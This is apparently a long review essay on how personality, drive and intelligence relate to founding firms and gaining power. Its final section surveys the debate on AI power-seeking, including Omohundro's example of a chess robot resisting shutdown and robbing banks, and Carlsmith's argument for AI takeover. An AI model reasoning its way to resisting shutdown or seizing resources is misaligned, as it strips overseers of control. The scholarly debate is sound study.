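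The result for power is suggestive at best. It fell just short of statistical significance, and Wainer and Rubin looked for a curve only after a straight line had failed to fit the data for achievement. Sales at one of the 18 companies fell by half, which alone would lower the average of a group of nine by more than five percentage points. Wainer and Rubin used a rank-based test, which limits such a company's effect on the significance level but not on the averages.

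The scores depended on who did the scoring. Harry Schrage, who collected the stories, had already scored them and reached substantially different conclusions. His achievement scores correlated only 0.60 with the Harvard group's. The Harvard group then rescored the stories and matched its first scores at 0.94, so Wainer and Rubin trusted the Harvard scores. But coders with the same training can agree closely and still make the same mistakes.

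The study also used the older definition of the power motive, so its curve may partly reflect a fear of weakness. Kostanić's curves for Croatian managers came from questionnaires and do not replicate the study's curve.

### Starting a firm and succeeding with one

In 2004, Christopher Collins, Paul Hanges and Edwin Locke pooled 41 studies of achievement motivation. According to the summary by Kerr, Kerr and Xu (2017) in *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs*, people in entrepreneurial careers had more achievement motivation than people in other careers. The motive also predicted how well entrepreneurs performed, whether researchers measured it with stories or questionnaires. If the two kinds of measure capture different motives, as dual-motive theory holds, each motive may help founders in its own way.

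In 2006 Hao Zhao and Scott Seibert pooled 23 studies that compared entrepreneurs with managers on the Big Five. Entrepreneurs were more open to experience, more conscientious, less neurotic and less agreeable, and about equally extraverted. The largest difference was in conscientiousness, and it came from striving for achievement, as the two groups were equally dependable. This fits the research on upward job changes, since reliability alone gives an employee no particular reason to leave and start a company.

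Comparing founders with managers can only help explain who becomes a founder. On which founders succeed, Kerr and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Andreas Rauch and Michael Frese, in which need for achievement correlated 0.30 with business success, more than any other trait they examined. Stress tolerance correlated 0.20 and willingness to take risks only 0.10. With a correlation of 0.30, a founder two standard deviations above the mean in need for achievement would have about a 3.5% chance of being among the most successful 1% of founders.

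Risk-taking shows why starting a business and succeeding at it need separate study. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 60 studies, Zhao and colleagues found that people willing to take risks were more likely to want to start a business and to do so, but their businesses did not grow or succeed more than others. Someone who only compared founders with employees would find that founders are more willing to take risks, and might wrongly advise them to take more.

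The correlation of 0.30 probably overstates how much the motive contributes to success. In many of the studies, researchers questioned founders whose firms were already doing well or badly, and success may make founders feel more ambitious. Prospective studies have had mixed results. One researcher followed students from a Swedish entrepreneurship program for 11 years and found that the need for achievement did not predict who started a business. Another team interviewed 227 Austrian founders three times between 1998 and 2005 and found that the need for achievement predicted their first sales revenues but not whether their firms survived in the longer term.

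Gartner (1989), in *Who Is an Entrepreneur Is the Wrong Question*, argued that researchers should study how organizations come into being, rather than describe founders to explain why they start firms when others in similar conditions do not. He also objected that researchers defined entrepreneurs in incompatible ways, a problem Kerr and colleagues found again three decades later. Their review covers founders backed by venture capital, owners of small local businesses and students taking a course in entrepreneurship. Many of these studies would count a plumber who works alone and wants to keep working alone as an entrepreneur, although that plumber has no more power over other people than an employed one does.

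### Founders' tweets before they started

Few founders of fast-growing companies have time for a personality test, so two teams estimated founders' personalities from their Twitter posts. Both teams took their outcome data from Crunchbase, a large online directory of start-ups.

Brandon Freiberg and Sandra Matz (2023), in *Founder personality and entrepreneurial outcomes*, studied about 10,500 founders. According to Columbia Business School, they trained a model to link people's language to their answers on personality tests, using data from 65,598 people who had taken the tests through a Facebook application. They then applied the model to the tweets that founders had written in the two years before starting their companies.

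Conscientious founders raised about $170,000 more in their first round of funding, from fewer investors, but their funded companies were 15% less likely to reach an exit, meaning a sale to another company or a stock exchange listing. A 15% reduction would lower an exit rate of 20%, for example, to 17%. More neurotic founders raised about $90,000 less and were 16% less likely to reach an exit. Open and agreeable founders were 5% more likely to raise a first round, but these traits made no difference after that.

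Extraversion was not significantly related to any of the outcomes, although it was the best predictor of power at work among the former students Anderson and colleagues studied. Being outgoing may matter more for rising among coworkers than for building a company that someone wants to buy.

The finding on conscientiousness is surprising because the trait is usually an advantage at work. Columbia Business School suggests that planning and attention to detail help a company at first, but that it needs flexibility and rapid change as it grows. This fits Wilmot's observation that conscientiousness predicts performance less well in complex jobs.

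Selection by investors could produce the same pattern, much as admissions could explain the negative correlation between ability and grit at West Point. If investors fund a company for either a very organized founder or an exceptionally good product, the disorganized founders who get money will have better products on average, so their companies will sell more often.

An exit is also a poor measure of power, because a founder who sells a company often gives up control of it. A founder who cared mainly about control might turn down every offer and keep the company private for decades. Freiberg and Matz's data would record that founder as having no exit. Conscientious founders may have been less able or less willing to sell.

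### What the 82.5% figure means

In the other, larger study, *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 21,187 companies with 25,214 founders. They counted a company as successful if it had been bought, had bought another company, or had listed on a stock exchange. By this definition, 3,442 companies (16%) were successful. The definition treats buying a company and selling one as equivalent, although buying gives a founder more people to direct and founders who sell often have no one left to direct.

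The study's best-known number is 82.5%, the accuracy with which McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm distinguished founders from employees. It correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees, and 82.5% is the average of the two. According to UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023), the algorithm "could distinguish successful start-up founders" with that accuracy. A reader could easily mistake the figure for the algorithm's accuracy in telling founders who will succeed from founders who will fail.

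The founders in this test were 4,400 people whose companies had raised more than $100,000, though some of those companies may have failed later. The 6,685 employees came from the 112 occupations in which people are least likely to have founded a company. An earlier version of the paper, *The Science of Startups* (2023), lists cashiers, palaeontologists, furniture removalists and bacteriologists among them. A technology founder's tweets are much easier to tell from a palaeontologist's than from an ambitious product manager's.

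With these accuracy rates, the algorithm would still be a poor way to find founders in the general population. On average across the 624 occupations in the earlier version, 2.5% of people had been founders. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people would include 25 founders. The algorithm would identify 19 of them, but it would also wrongly select 12% of the other 975, or 117 people. About one in seven of the people it selected would be a founder, and fewer would be successful founders.

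Founders differed most from employees in adventurousness, a liking for variety and new things. Founders were also less modest and more active. These results are mainly about who becomes a founder, but McCarthy and colleagues also report that adventurousness was more common in successful companies than in unsuccessful ones.

They compared successful and unsuccessful founding teams using the highest score in each team on each trait. The top scorers in successful teams were more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable. But larger teams tend to have higher top scores simply because they have more members. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a single founder's expected score is average, while the expected highest score among three founders is 0.85 standard deviations above average. Companies with three or more founders were also more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one.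 Additional founders bring more money and contacts, so team size could explain both the success and the higher top scores.

McCarthy and colleagues also sorted founders into six personality types and examined which combinations did best, controlling for other variables. Three kinds of trio were more than twice as likely to succeed as other combinations. In the Oxford Internet Institute's account, Fabian Stephany, one of the researchers, says that diverse teams are eight to ten times as likely to succeed as a company with a single founder, but that comparison again combines the effect of having more founders with the effect of their personalities.

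The results for trios are also uncertain. Six types can form 56 trios, and unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests, about three would be statistically significant by chance even if none had a real advantage. The data contain only 1.2 founders per company on average, so at most about 2,000 companies could have had personality scores for three founders.

### Whether tweets can stand in for a personality test

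Scores inferred from tweets are very noisy. If they correlated 0.40 with questionnaire scores and the errors were random, a true correlation of 0.25 between a trait and success would shrink to 0.10. Weak results in these studies therefore don't show that personality hardly matters.

McCarthy and colleagues used a commercial service from IBM and kept only founders with more than 150 words of tweets, for whom they report an average error below 12.7%. How accurate that is depends largely on how widely people's scores vary. If true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, guessing the average score for everybody would give an average error of only about 12 points.

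Errors that depend on success are a bigger problem, because they can create a correlation where none exists. Founders of thriving companies tweet about new products and conferences, and an algorithm may take those tweets as signs of an active and adventurous personality. McCarthy and colleagues mention research showing that business failure can change the language and emotional tone of entrepreneurs on social media. A founder could therefore look anxious because their company has just collapsed.

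Freiberg and Matz largely avoided this by using only tweets from before the company existed. McCarthy and colleagues report no such restriction. They argue that personality influences success and not the reverse, because personality stays stable in adulthood even through major events. The changes that Li and colleagues found in new supervisors cast some doubt on that stability. Even if founders' personalities never changed, what they tweeted about could, and the algorithm scores only the tweets.

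The timing may help explain why the two studies' results differ. Freiberg and Matz found that conscientiousness was associated with fewer exits and that extraversion made no difference, while McCarthy and colleagues found that the highest scores within teams were higher for both traits in successful teams. Freiberg and Matz's result is better evidence about cause, although the tweets they used, from the two years before founding, may already reflect a person's preparations to start a company.

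### A questionnaire for founders who have already succeeded

*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (Danilovska, Klados and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for founders, based partly on the autobiographies of very successful ones. The 31 items cover six characteristics, including "relentless resilience", courageous decision-making and curiosity.

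Danilovska and colleagues compared 6,142 successful founders with 2,004 corporate managers and 1,861 people who hoped to become entrepreneurs. Founders qualified if, for example, their companies had raised over $1 million in more than one round, or had sold for more than $3 million. The founders scored 0.83 to 1.77 standard deviations higher than the other groups, depending on the characteristic and the comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, a random founder would score higher than a random member of the other group 72% to 89% of the time. Danilovska and colleagues point out that studies of broad traits such as the Big Five usually find differences of only 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations.

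These gaps are very large for personality research, but Danilovska and colleagues left out the most important comparison group, founders who had not met the benchmarks, because those founders might still succeed later. Without them, we can't tell whether the questionnaire identifies successful founders or founders in general. The gaps would be the same even if founders who had gone bankrupt scored as high on resilience as the successful ones.

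The successful founders also answered after their success. Someone who has sold a company for $3 million has better evidence of having made brave decisions than a student who hopes to start one. The aspiring entrepreneurs were younger, with 55% under 30 compared with 5.5% of the founders, so many of them may have had little chance to find out how resilient they are.

Danilovska and colleagues also report that the six characteristics explain 71% of the common variance. This figure describes how well the answers fit together within the questionnaire. They say it does not measure how well the scale explains the success of companies, and they call for prospective studies to test whether the scale can predict success. They collected the answers between 2015 and 2017, so what became of many of the aspiring entrepreneurs should already be known. If their answers could still be linked to their names,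 comparing those who later built companies with those who did not would be a much better test. But the researchers received the data fully anonymized, so they would probably have to start again with new participants.

### Trying again

Most founders fail. Kerr and colleagues cite figures showing that more than half of start-ups have closed after six years and that three quarters of entrepreneurs leave with no equity. Founders are often advised not to give up. *The Science of Startups* mentions the lubricant WD-40, named after the 40th attempt at its formula. The story is true, but people who gave up after 40 failed attempts at some other formula have no famous product, so their stories are less likely to be told.

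Studies of serial founders, people who start one company after another, can test whether experience helps. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers and colleagues examined founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with about 20% for first-time founders and only slightly more for founders who had failed before.

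The modest record of founders who had failed before suggests that failure teaches less than people often claim. But part of what they learned may be hidden, because a failure is also a sign that a founder may be less able than average. Suppose that half of all founders are strong, with a 30% chance of success each time, and half are weak, with a 10% chance, and that nobody learns anything. The results for a second company would then be:

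- First-time founders, for comparison: 20% succeed.
- After a success, three quarters of the founders are strong, so 25% succeed.
- After a failure, about 44% are strong, so 19% succeed.

In this example, founders who have failed do slightly worse than beginners. If real founders who have failed do as well as beginners or slightly better, they may have learned something. But investors may also have refused to back the weakest of them a second time, which would raise the average even if no one had learned anything.

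Founders who have succeeded before may do better in their next company for reasons other than skill at running it. Gompers and colleagues found that part of these founders' advantage came from choosing the right industry at the right time. Suppliers and investors may also be more willing to commit to founders who have already succeeded, so a lucky first success could make a second more likely, much as winning a close election made candidates more likely to run again.

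Yian Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, asked what distinguishes people who eventually succeed after several failures from those who never do. They compared research grant applications, start-ups and terrorist attacks.

In their model, each attempt has many parts, such as a start-up's product, price and sales team. For each part, a person can either reuse the best version from earlier attempts or create a new one, which may be better or worse. People differ in how many earlier attempts they draw on. Someone who remembers only the last attempt may throw away a good pricing plan from two companies ago, while someone who draws on all of them can keep it and spend the time on what went wrong.

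The model has a threshold for how many past attempts people draw on. Below it, people keep changing things without improving, however often they try. Above it, each attempt builds on earlier ones, so attempts get better and take less time to prepare. Two people who differ only slightly in how much they learn can therefore end up with very different results. The data fitted this prediction. Among people who eventually succeeded, the gaps between failures tended to get shorter, while the others showed no such pattern.

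Persistence can help founders much more if they learn from each attempt. Without learning, five attempts with a 10% chance each give the 41% chance of at least one success calculated earlier. If a founder learns enough to raise the chance by three percentage points each time, to 22% at the fifth attempt, the overall chance rises to 58%. To match that without learning, the founder would need more than eight attempts, and few people have the money or time to start that many companies.

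This may be one reason grit predicts success only modestly, since someone who keeps repeating the same mistake can still get a high grit score.

Yin and colleagues inferred learning mainly from the timing and results of attempts, because they could not observe what anyone had learned. Shorter gaps between attempts could also mean that a person had more money or better contacts, which would help with the next attempt even if the person had learned nothing. Some of the people who stopped might have succeeded if they had tried once more.

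## From 2014: intelligence and drive compared in whole populations

Founders who learn from their failures probably need intelligence as well as persistence, but McClelland thought psychologists overrated intelligence. In 1973 he argued that intelligence tests predict success poorly and that employers should test for the competences a job requires. In 1991 Gerald Barrett and Robert Depinet replied that the tests predict success well.

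Barrett and Depinet were right that there is a relationship. Strenze (2007) writes that research leaves little doubt that people with higher scores are better educated, hold more prestigious jobs and earn more. But the same correlation can count as predicting "poorly" or "well", depending on whether an employer is judging one applicant or hundreds.

Studies of leadership are more relevant to power than studies of income. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 independent samples and found a corrected correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, which rose to 0.27 when they also corrected for range restriction. The 0.27 is close to the 0.25 that Anderson and colleagues found for extraversion and power among former students. Grades did not predict power in Anderson's study, but they are a poor measure of intelligence.

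Intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership when other people judged the leader's intelligence than when researchers used a written test. People may assume that leaders are clever, so the written tests are better evidence. Scores on those tests had a correlation of only 0.17 with leadership as others perceived it.

Personality predicts leadership about as well as intelligence does. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) report that earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and effective leadership. None of those analyses examined personality and intelligence together, so it was unclear whether each predicted leadership independently or the same people tended to have both. Conscription records allow a better comparison because nearly all the men in a country took the same tests before their careers began.

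### What the Swedish army measured

Between 1970 and 1996, the Swedish army gave almost every young man a two-day examination, usually at age 18. A written test covered inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed and rated each conscript. Both scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of a little under 2.

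Economists often call the interview rating noncognitive ability. The psychologist judged four qualities, which the army called social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) lists 12 components of these qualities. Only four are close to drive: perseverance, carrying out plans, staying focused and showing initiative without outside pressure. The others include having friends, being independent and tolerating stress. A calm, popular man of average persistence could therefore get the same rating as a shy, nervous man who was very persistent.

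The rating also does not measure need for power. A strong desire to serve in the army did not raise it and could even lower it. A man who said he badly wanted to command others would have gained nothing unless the psychologist took this as a sign of initiative or responsibility.

The two scores are not fully independent either. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, the psychologist saw the conscript's cognitive score, school grades and fitness results before the interview, and may have judged clever men more generously. They also use a leadership score, which the army gave only to the roughly six in ten men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test. The data exclude women.

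### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the conscripts' scores to company records from 2004 to 2010. A first version circulated in 2014. Of about 1.3 million men, 26,000 had run a company during those years. The table shows how many standard deviations the average member of each group scored above the average for all men.

| Group | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability |
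|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of small companies (assets under $13 million) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Chief executives of large companies (assets over $1.3 billion) | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| Physicians | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Lawyers | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Finance professionals | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Chief executives of large companies were about as intelligent as engineers and less intelligent than physicians. They differed most from the other professionals in the interview rating, scoring more than half a standard deviation above the physicians.

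The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability. Adams and colleagues combined the two scores with height, which also predicts who becomes a chief executive. They weighted each trait by how well it predicted this outcome, giving 58% of the weight to noncognitive ability, 31% to cognitive ability and 12% to height. On this combined measure, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men.

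More than 60,000 men had a better combination than that, but only 148 men in the data ran a large company. Half of them, 74 men, were among those 60,000. A man in this group therefore had about a 1 in 800 chance of running a large company, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for everyone else, which made him about 20 times as likely to get such a job.

Some of these men preferred medicine or research, but about 18,000 were company managers, including 3,610 who ran smaller firms. Adams and colleagues therefore doubt that preferences explain why so few reached the top. Even if only one in ten of these managers wanted to run a large company, there would have been 1,800 candidates for a small number of posts. Ambition may still have influenced which of them succeeded, but the army did not measure it.

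Twelve of the 148 chief executives scored 5 or lower on the cognitive test, which is average at best, and 13 scored 5 or lower in the interview. Adams and colleagues' conclusion that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top is therefore too strong in calling them necessary.

The traits explain little of the high pay of chief executives. Those at large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and almost 10 times as much when Adams and colleagues held the three traits constant. On the logarithmic scale of their regression, the traits account for about a tenth of the premium, compared with about a quarter for physicians, lawyers and engineers.

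### Politicians and their brothers

Dal Bó and colleagues studied candidates for Swedish municipal councils and the national parliament in six elections from 1991 to 2010. The table shows the male candidates' average scores on the army's scale from 1 to 9.

| Group | Leadership score | Cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Council candidates who were not elected | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Elected councillors | 5.9 | 6.0 |
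| Mayors | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Members of parliament scored 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations above average on both traits, so the two distinguished them about equally. The scores do not match power exactly, since Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

In 2011, university economists scored higher than mayors on the cognitive test, averaging 7.0 against 6.2, but lower for leadership, averaging 5.9 against 6.4. A high test score alone does not draw people into office, though economists may simply prefer research to politics.

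To test whether politicians score well only because they come from privileged families, Dal Bó and colleagues compared them with their siblings (only brothers for the army scores). On the leadership score, the gap between elected councillors and their brothers was 78% as large as the gap between councillors and the population. On the cognitive score, it was 70% as large. Individual differences therefore mattered even between brothers.

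Because brothers tend to resemble each other, politicians' brothers would score above average even if parties chose politicians purely on their own scores. If brothers' scores correlate 0.40, the politicians' brothers would be 40% of the way from the population average to the politicians' average. The brothers in the Swedish data were closer to the population average than that, so their above-average scores are not evidence of privilege. But the comparison between brothers cannot show that the scores themselves got anyone elected, because the brother with the higher score may also have had, for example, a better education.

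Local politicians also show little sign of coming from privileged families. In 1979 the fathers of councillors and mayors had about the same average income rank as other fathers. The fathers of members of parliament ranked about eight percentiles higher. The fathers of doctors and chief executives were much more often rich, so a wealthy family may help more in Swedish business than in politics.

Most councillors do political work in their spare time for little pay. Torsten Persson (2020), in *Political Economics II*, the slides for a university course, uses a simple model to explain who would accept this. Persson is one of Dal Bó's co-authors. In the model, a person enters politics if the satisfaction they get from it, p, is at least as large as the income they expect to lose:

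p ≥ δγy − π(w − (1 − δ)γy)

Here y is the person's present income, γ is the factor by which that income would grow outside politics, and δ is the share of later income that political work costs them. The chance of becoming mayor is π, and w is the mayor's pay. With illustrative values of 1.2 for γ, 0.1 for δ, 0.05 for π and 700,000 kronor for w, someone who earns 500,000 kronor needs satisfaction worth at least 52,000 kronor, and someone who earns a million needs at least 139,000.

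The person with twice the income must value political work nearly three times as highly. If intelligent people earn more, those who enter politics should therefore be unusually keen on it. Persson means a wish to serve the public, but enjoyment of influence would have the same effect in the model. Dal Bó and colleagues measured neither motive, so their data leave out some of what distinguishes able politicians from equally able people outside politics.

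The selection of able politicians may also have weakened. Persson reports that politicians from the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party, have lower average ability than those from other parties. The party's vote share grew from 1% in 1998 to 17.5% in 2018.

### Top earners

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the conscription scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose strongly with wages overall but leveled off above €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. If intelligence mattered most at the top, the highest earners should have scored highest.

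Cognitive ability also leveled off, though less clearly, in the most prestigious occupations. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau among Finnish men tested by their army. Average ability rose faster toward the top of the earnings distribution. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average cognitive score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings scored only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th. Scores from the Finnish personality test followed a similar curve.

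Terviö describes his draft as very preliminary and could not explain why the two countries differ. He used the same age range as Keuschnigg and colleagues, 35 to 45, and a similar test. In his data, a single figure replaces the wages of the top 1% in each year, which would tend to hide a rise in ability near the top, not create one. Until someone explains the difference, the Swedish plateau is weak evidence about top earners in general.

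Even in Sweden, the plateau may depend on who is compared. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose with their cognitive ability in roughly a straight line. This can be true even if ability levels off among all high earners, because high earners come from different occupations. Physicians scored higher than chief executives of large companies but earned less than a seventh as much. Moving up the income scale therefore partly means moving from physicians to executives, who are no more intelligent.

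### Dividing the variance between two traits

Dal Bó and colleagues published the three correlations needed to compare the army's two scores as predictors of the same outcome. Their outcome is an earnings score, which measures how much more a person earns than people of the same age, education, sector and municipality. Among Swedish men in 2011, it correlated 0.167 with the cognitive score and 0.201 with the leadership score, which correlated 0.338 with each other. The share of the variance that the two scores explain together is:

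R² = (0.167² + 0.201² − 2 × 0.167 × 0.201 × 0.338) / (1 − 0.338²) ≈ 0.051

On its own, the leadership score explains 0.201², or 4.0%, and the cognitive score explains 0.167², or 2.8%. These add up to more than 5.1% because the scores overlap. The variance divides as follows:

- Leadership score only: 2.4%.
- Cognitive score only: 1.1%.
- Either score, because they overlap: 1.7%.
- Neither score: about 95%.

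The leadership score therefore adds about twice as much as the cognitive score does. But we can't tell from the data which trait is responsible for the overlap. Some of it would be due to intelligence if intelligent boys become more confident because they do well at school, and some to persistence if persistent boys do better on tests because they concentrate for longer.

The choice of outcome also puts intelligence at a disadvantage, because earnings are scored relative to people with the same level of education, and education is one of the main ways intelligence could raise income. Years of education correlated 0.51 with the cognitive score but only 0.30 with the leadership score. Earnings are also a poor measure of power, so these percentages cannot be read as shares of political or business success.

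### Why no fixed share of power comes from motivation

The split depends on how reliable the measures are. Suppose the cognitive test has a reliability of 0.80, the interview has a reliability of only 0.50, and the earnings score contains no error. Correcting for measurement error then gives correlations with earnings of 0.19 for the cognitive score and 0.28 for the leadership score, and a correlation of 0.53 between the two scores. The leadership score adds 4.8 percentage points to what the cognitive score explains, while the cognitive score adds only 0.2 points to what the leadership score explains. The leadership score therefore adds almost 30 times as much as the cognitive score, compared with twice as much before the correction.

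A different measure of drive can reverse the result. In the German population study of grit, cognitive ability was about three times as strongly associated with income as grit was. The German questionnaire covered persistence, while the Swedish psychologists also judged whether a man was sociable and calm. Much of the advantage of noncognitive ability in Sweden could therefore come from social skill and emotional stability.

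The range of each trait also affects how strongly it correlates with success. Among the chief executives of large Swedish companies, cognitive scores spread only 63% as widely as in the population, and noncognitive scores 76% as widely. If both traits correlated 0.25 with some measure of success in the population, the correlations among these executives would be about 0.16 for cognitive ability and 0.19 for noncognitive ability. Noncognitive ability would then explain 3.7% of the variance among the executives and cognitive ability 2.6%, even though both would predict success equally well in the population.

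The results also depend on which career stage researchers examine. Adams and colleagues found that noncognitive ability had about twice the effect of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive, but cognitive ability had a slightly larger effect in predicting pay among chief executives.

Motivation and intelligence may also multiply each other's effects. Suppose that 1% of ordinary people stand for office and 20% of those who stand win, so 0.2% of ordinary people hold office. Suppose also that strong motivation doubles the chance of standing and high intelligence doubles the chance of winning. Either quality alone raises the chance of holding office to 0.4%, and both together raise it to 0.8%. Of the extra 0.6 percentage points, motivation alone would have produced 0.2 and intelligence alone another 0.2. The remaining 0.2 requires both, so any division of it between them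 is arbitrary.

The share of variance that personal traits explain also depends on institutions. Cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height explained about 5% of the variance in company size among chief executives outside family firms, but only about 1% among heirs who ran a family firm. The heirs had above-average scores, but their relatives had given them a company to run, and its size depended mostly on what earlier generations had built.

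When an outcome is rare, traits that explain little of the variance can also go with a considerable advantage. The three traits explained only 0.7% of the variance in whether a man was a chief executive in a given year. But only about 1.1% of men were chief executives, and the chance rose by 0.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of noncognitive ability, with the other traits held constant. A man one standard deviation above average in noncognitive ability was therefore about one and a half times as likely to run a company as the average man.

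All these studies leave most of the variance unexplained, probably in large part because of opportunity, family background and luck. Adams and colleagues mention early contacts and a lucky internship, either of which could permanently put a less talented person ahead of a more talented one. The researchers who studied top earners say that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

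That is plausible, but the study measured cognitive ability, not luck. The unexplained part also contains measurement error and every trait the army did not test, including the need for power, so crediting all of it to either luck or ambition would be unjustified.

Researchers also cannot fully separate these traits from family background. Adams and colleagues cite a study of Swedish twins in which genes and the environment that brothers share accounted for 66% to 93% of the variation in cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. A man's parents might, for example, both teach him to persist and introduce him to his first employer.

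## What the human evidence would require of an AI

The conscripts in Sweden and Finland already had motives from evolution and upbringing when they took their tests. An AI system has only the goals that its training and its users give it. Researchers disagree about whether such a system would seek power, and in particular whether it would need a motive like those that psychologists measure in people.

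### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think an AI system would have no reason to take over the world. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not supply the goal. Humans want to dominate because they descend from primates that were often violent and whose social rank helped them reproduce. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no instinct to survive or dominate.

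LeCun and Zador use elephants to support the link between dominance and reproduction. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight for dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", according to the introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

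LeCun also argues, in CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. This is weak evidence, since most very clever people would hold no high office even if intelligence helped them get it. LeCun's claim is also about who wants power, and people can want it without getting it. Paulhus and Williams's finding that Machiavellianism was unrelated to intelligence supports him better, though being cynical about people is not the same as wanting to rule them.

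### Power as a means to other goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with LeCun that intelligence does not determine goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system's only goal might be to count grains of sand. Unlike LeCun, Bostrom thinks that even a harmless goal can give a system reasons to seek power.

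The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that the robot should try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. More computing power would improve its play, and so would money for chess books and tutors. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he concludes that the robot would have reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. Omohundro (2008) attributes such behavior to the nature of goal-driven systems and expects it unless designers take special precautions.

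Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals. In the same way, an AI could pursue power without the satisfaction in affecting others that defines the need for power. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, argues that dominance, too, is usually a means to something else, such as food or a mate among animals.

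Joseph Carlsmith uses the idea in a longer argument about the risk of catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. His argument, as Thorstad sets it out in the paper discussed below, has six steps:

- By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
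- Giving them the right goals will be much harder than building systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith is cautious about how much planning future AI systems will need. Planning is useful for storing food for the winter, so someone who reasoned only from its usefulness might wrongly conclude that a squirrel burying nuts has a plan.

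### Whether useful power is worth pursuing

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) argues that power may be useful to have without being worth pursuing, a distinction that Bostrom's argument overlooks. For example, a billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligent system with randomly chosen desires. Given any two actions, the system is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is seizing resources. But he also finds that it somewhat favors actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later.

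The last tendency is closest to seeking power. Suppose the system is offered five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires are random, there is a one in five chance that it likes the first prize best, so it will wait 80% of the time. But keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, a safe choice ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette brings the same choice again. A system with random desires is more likely to play roulette than to make the safe choice.

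Gallow concludes that these tendencies offer at best weak support for Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. His result depends on treating desires as random, but developers do not choose goals at random. Training could make a system less interested in resources than one with random desires, or more interested if the training rewards success in business and strategy.

Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system could pursue power without pursuing enough to cause a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

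Thorstad also criticizes a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, a system does better by keeping more options open. They inferred that most systems would avoid being shut down. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state in their model with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the system can never leave. By the same reasoning, most systems would then choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd because the states are so alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behavior.

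His evidence from an actual AI model is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Like a politician's answers to a personality questionnaire, the model's answer may not match its behavior.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument, showing that a wide range of goals favor power but that many real choices cannot be ranked by how much power they bring. The prediction that an AI will pursue power is most useful for a system with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes.

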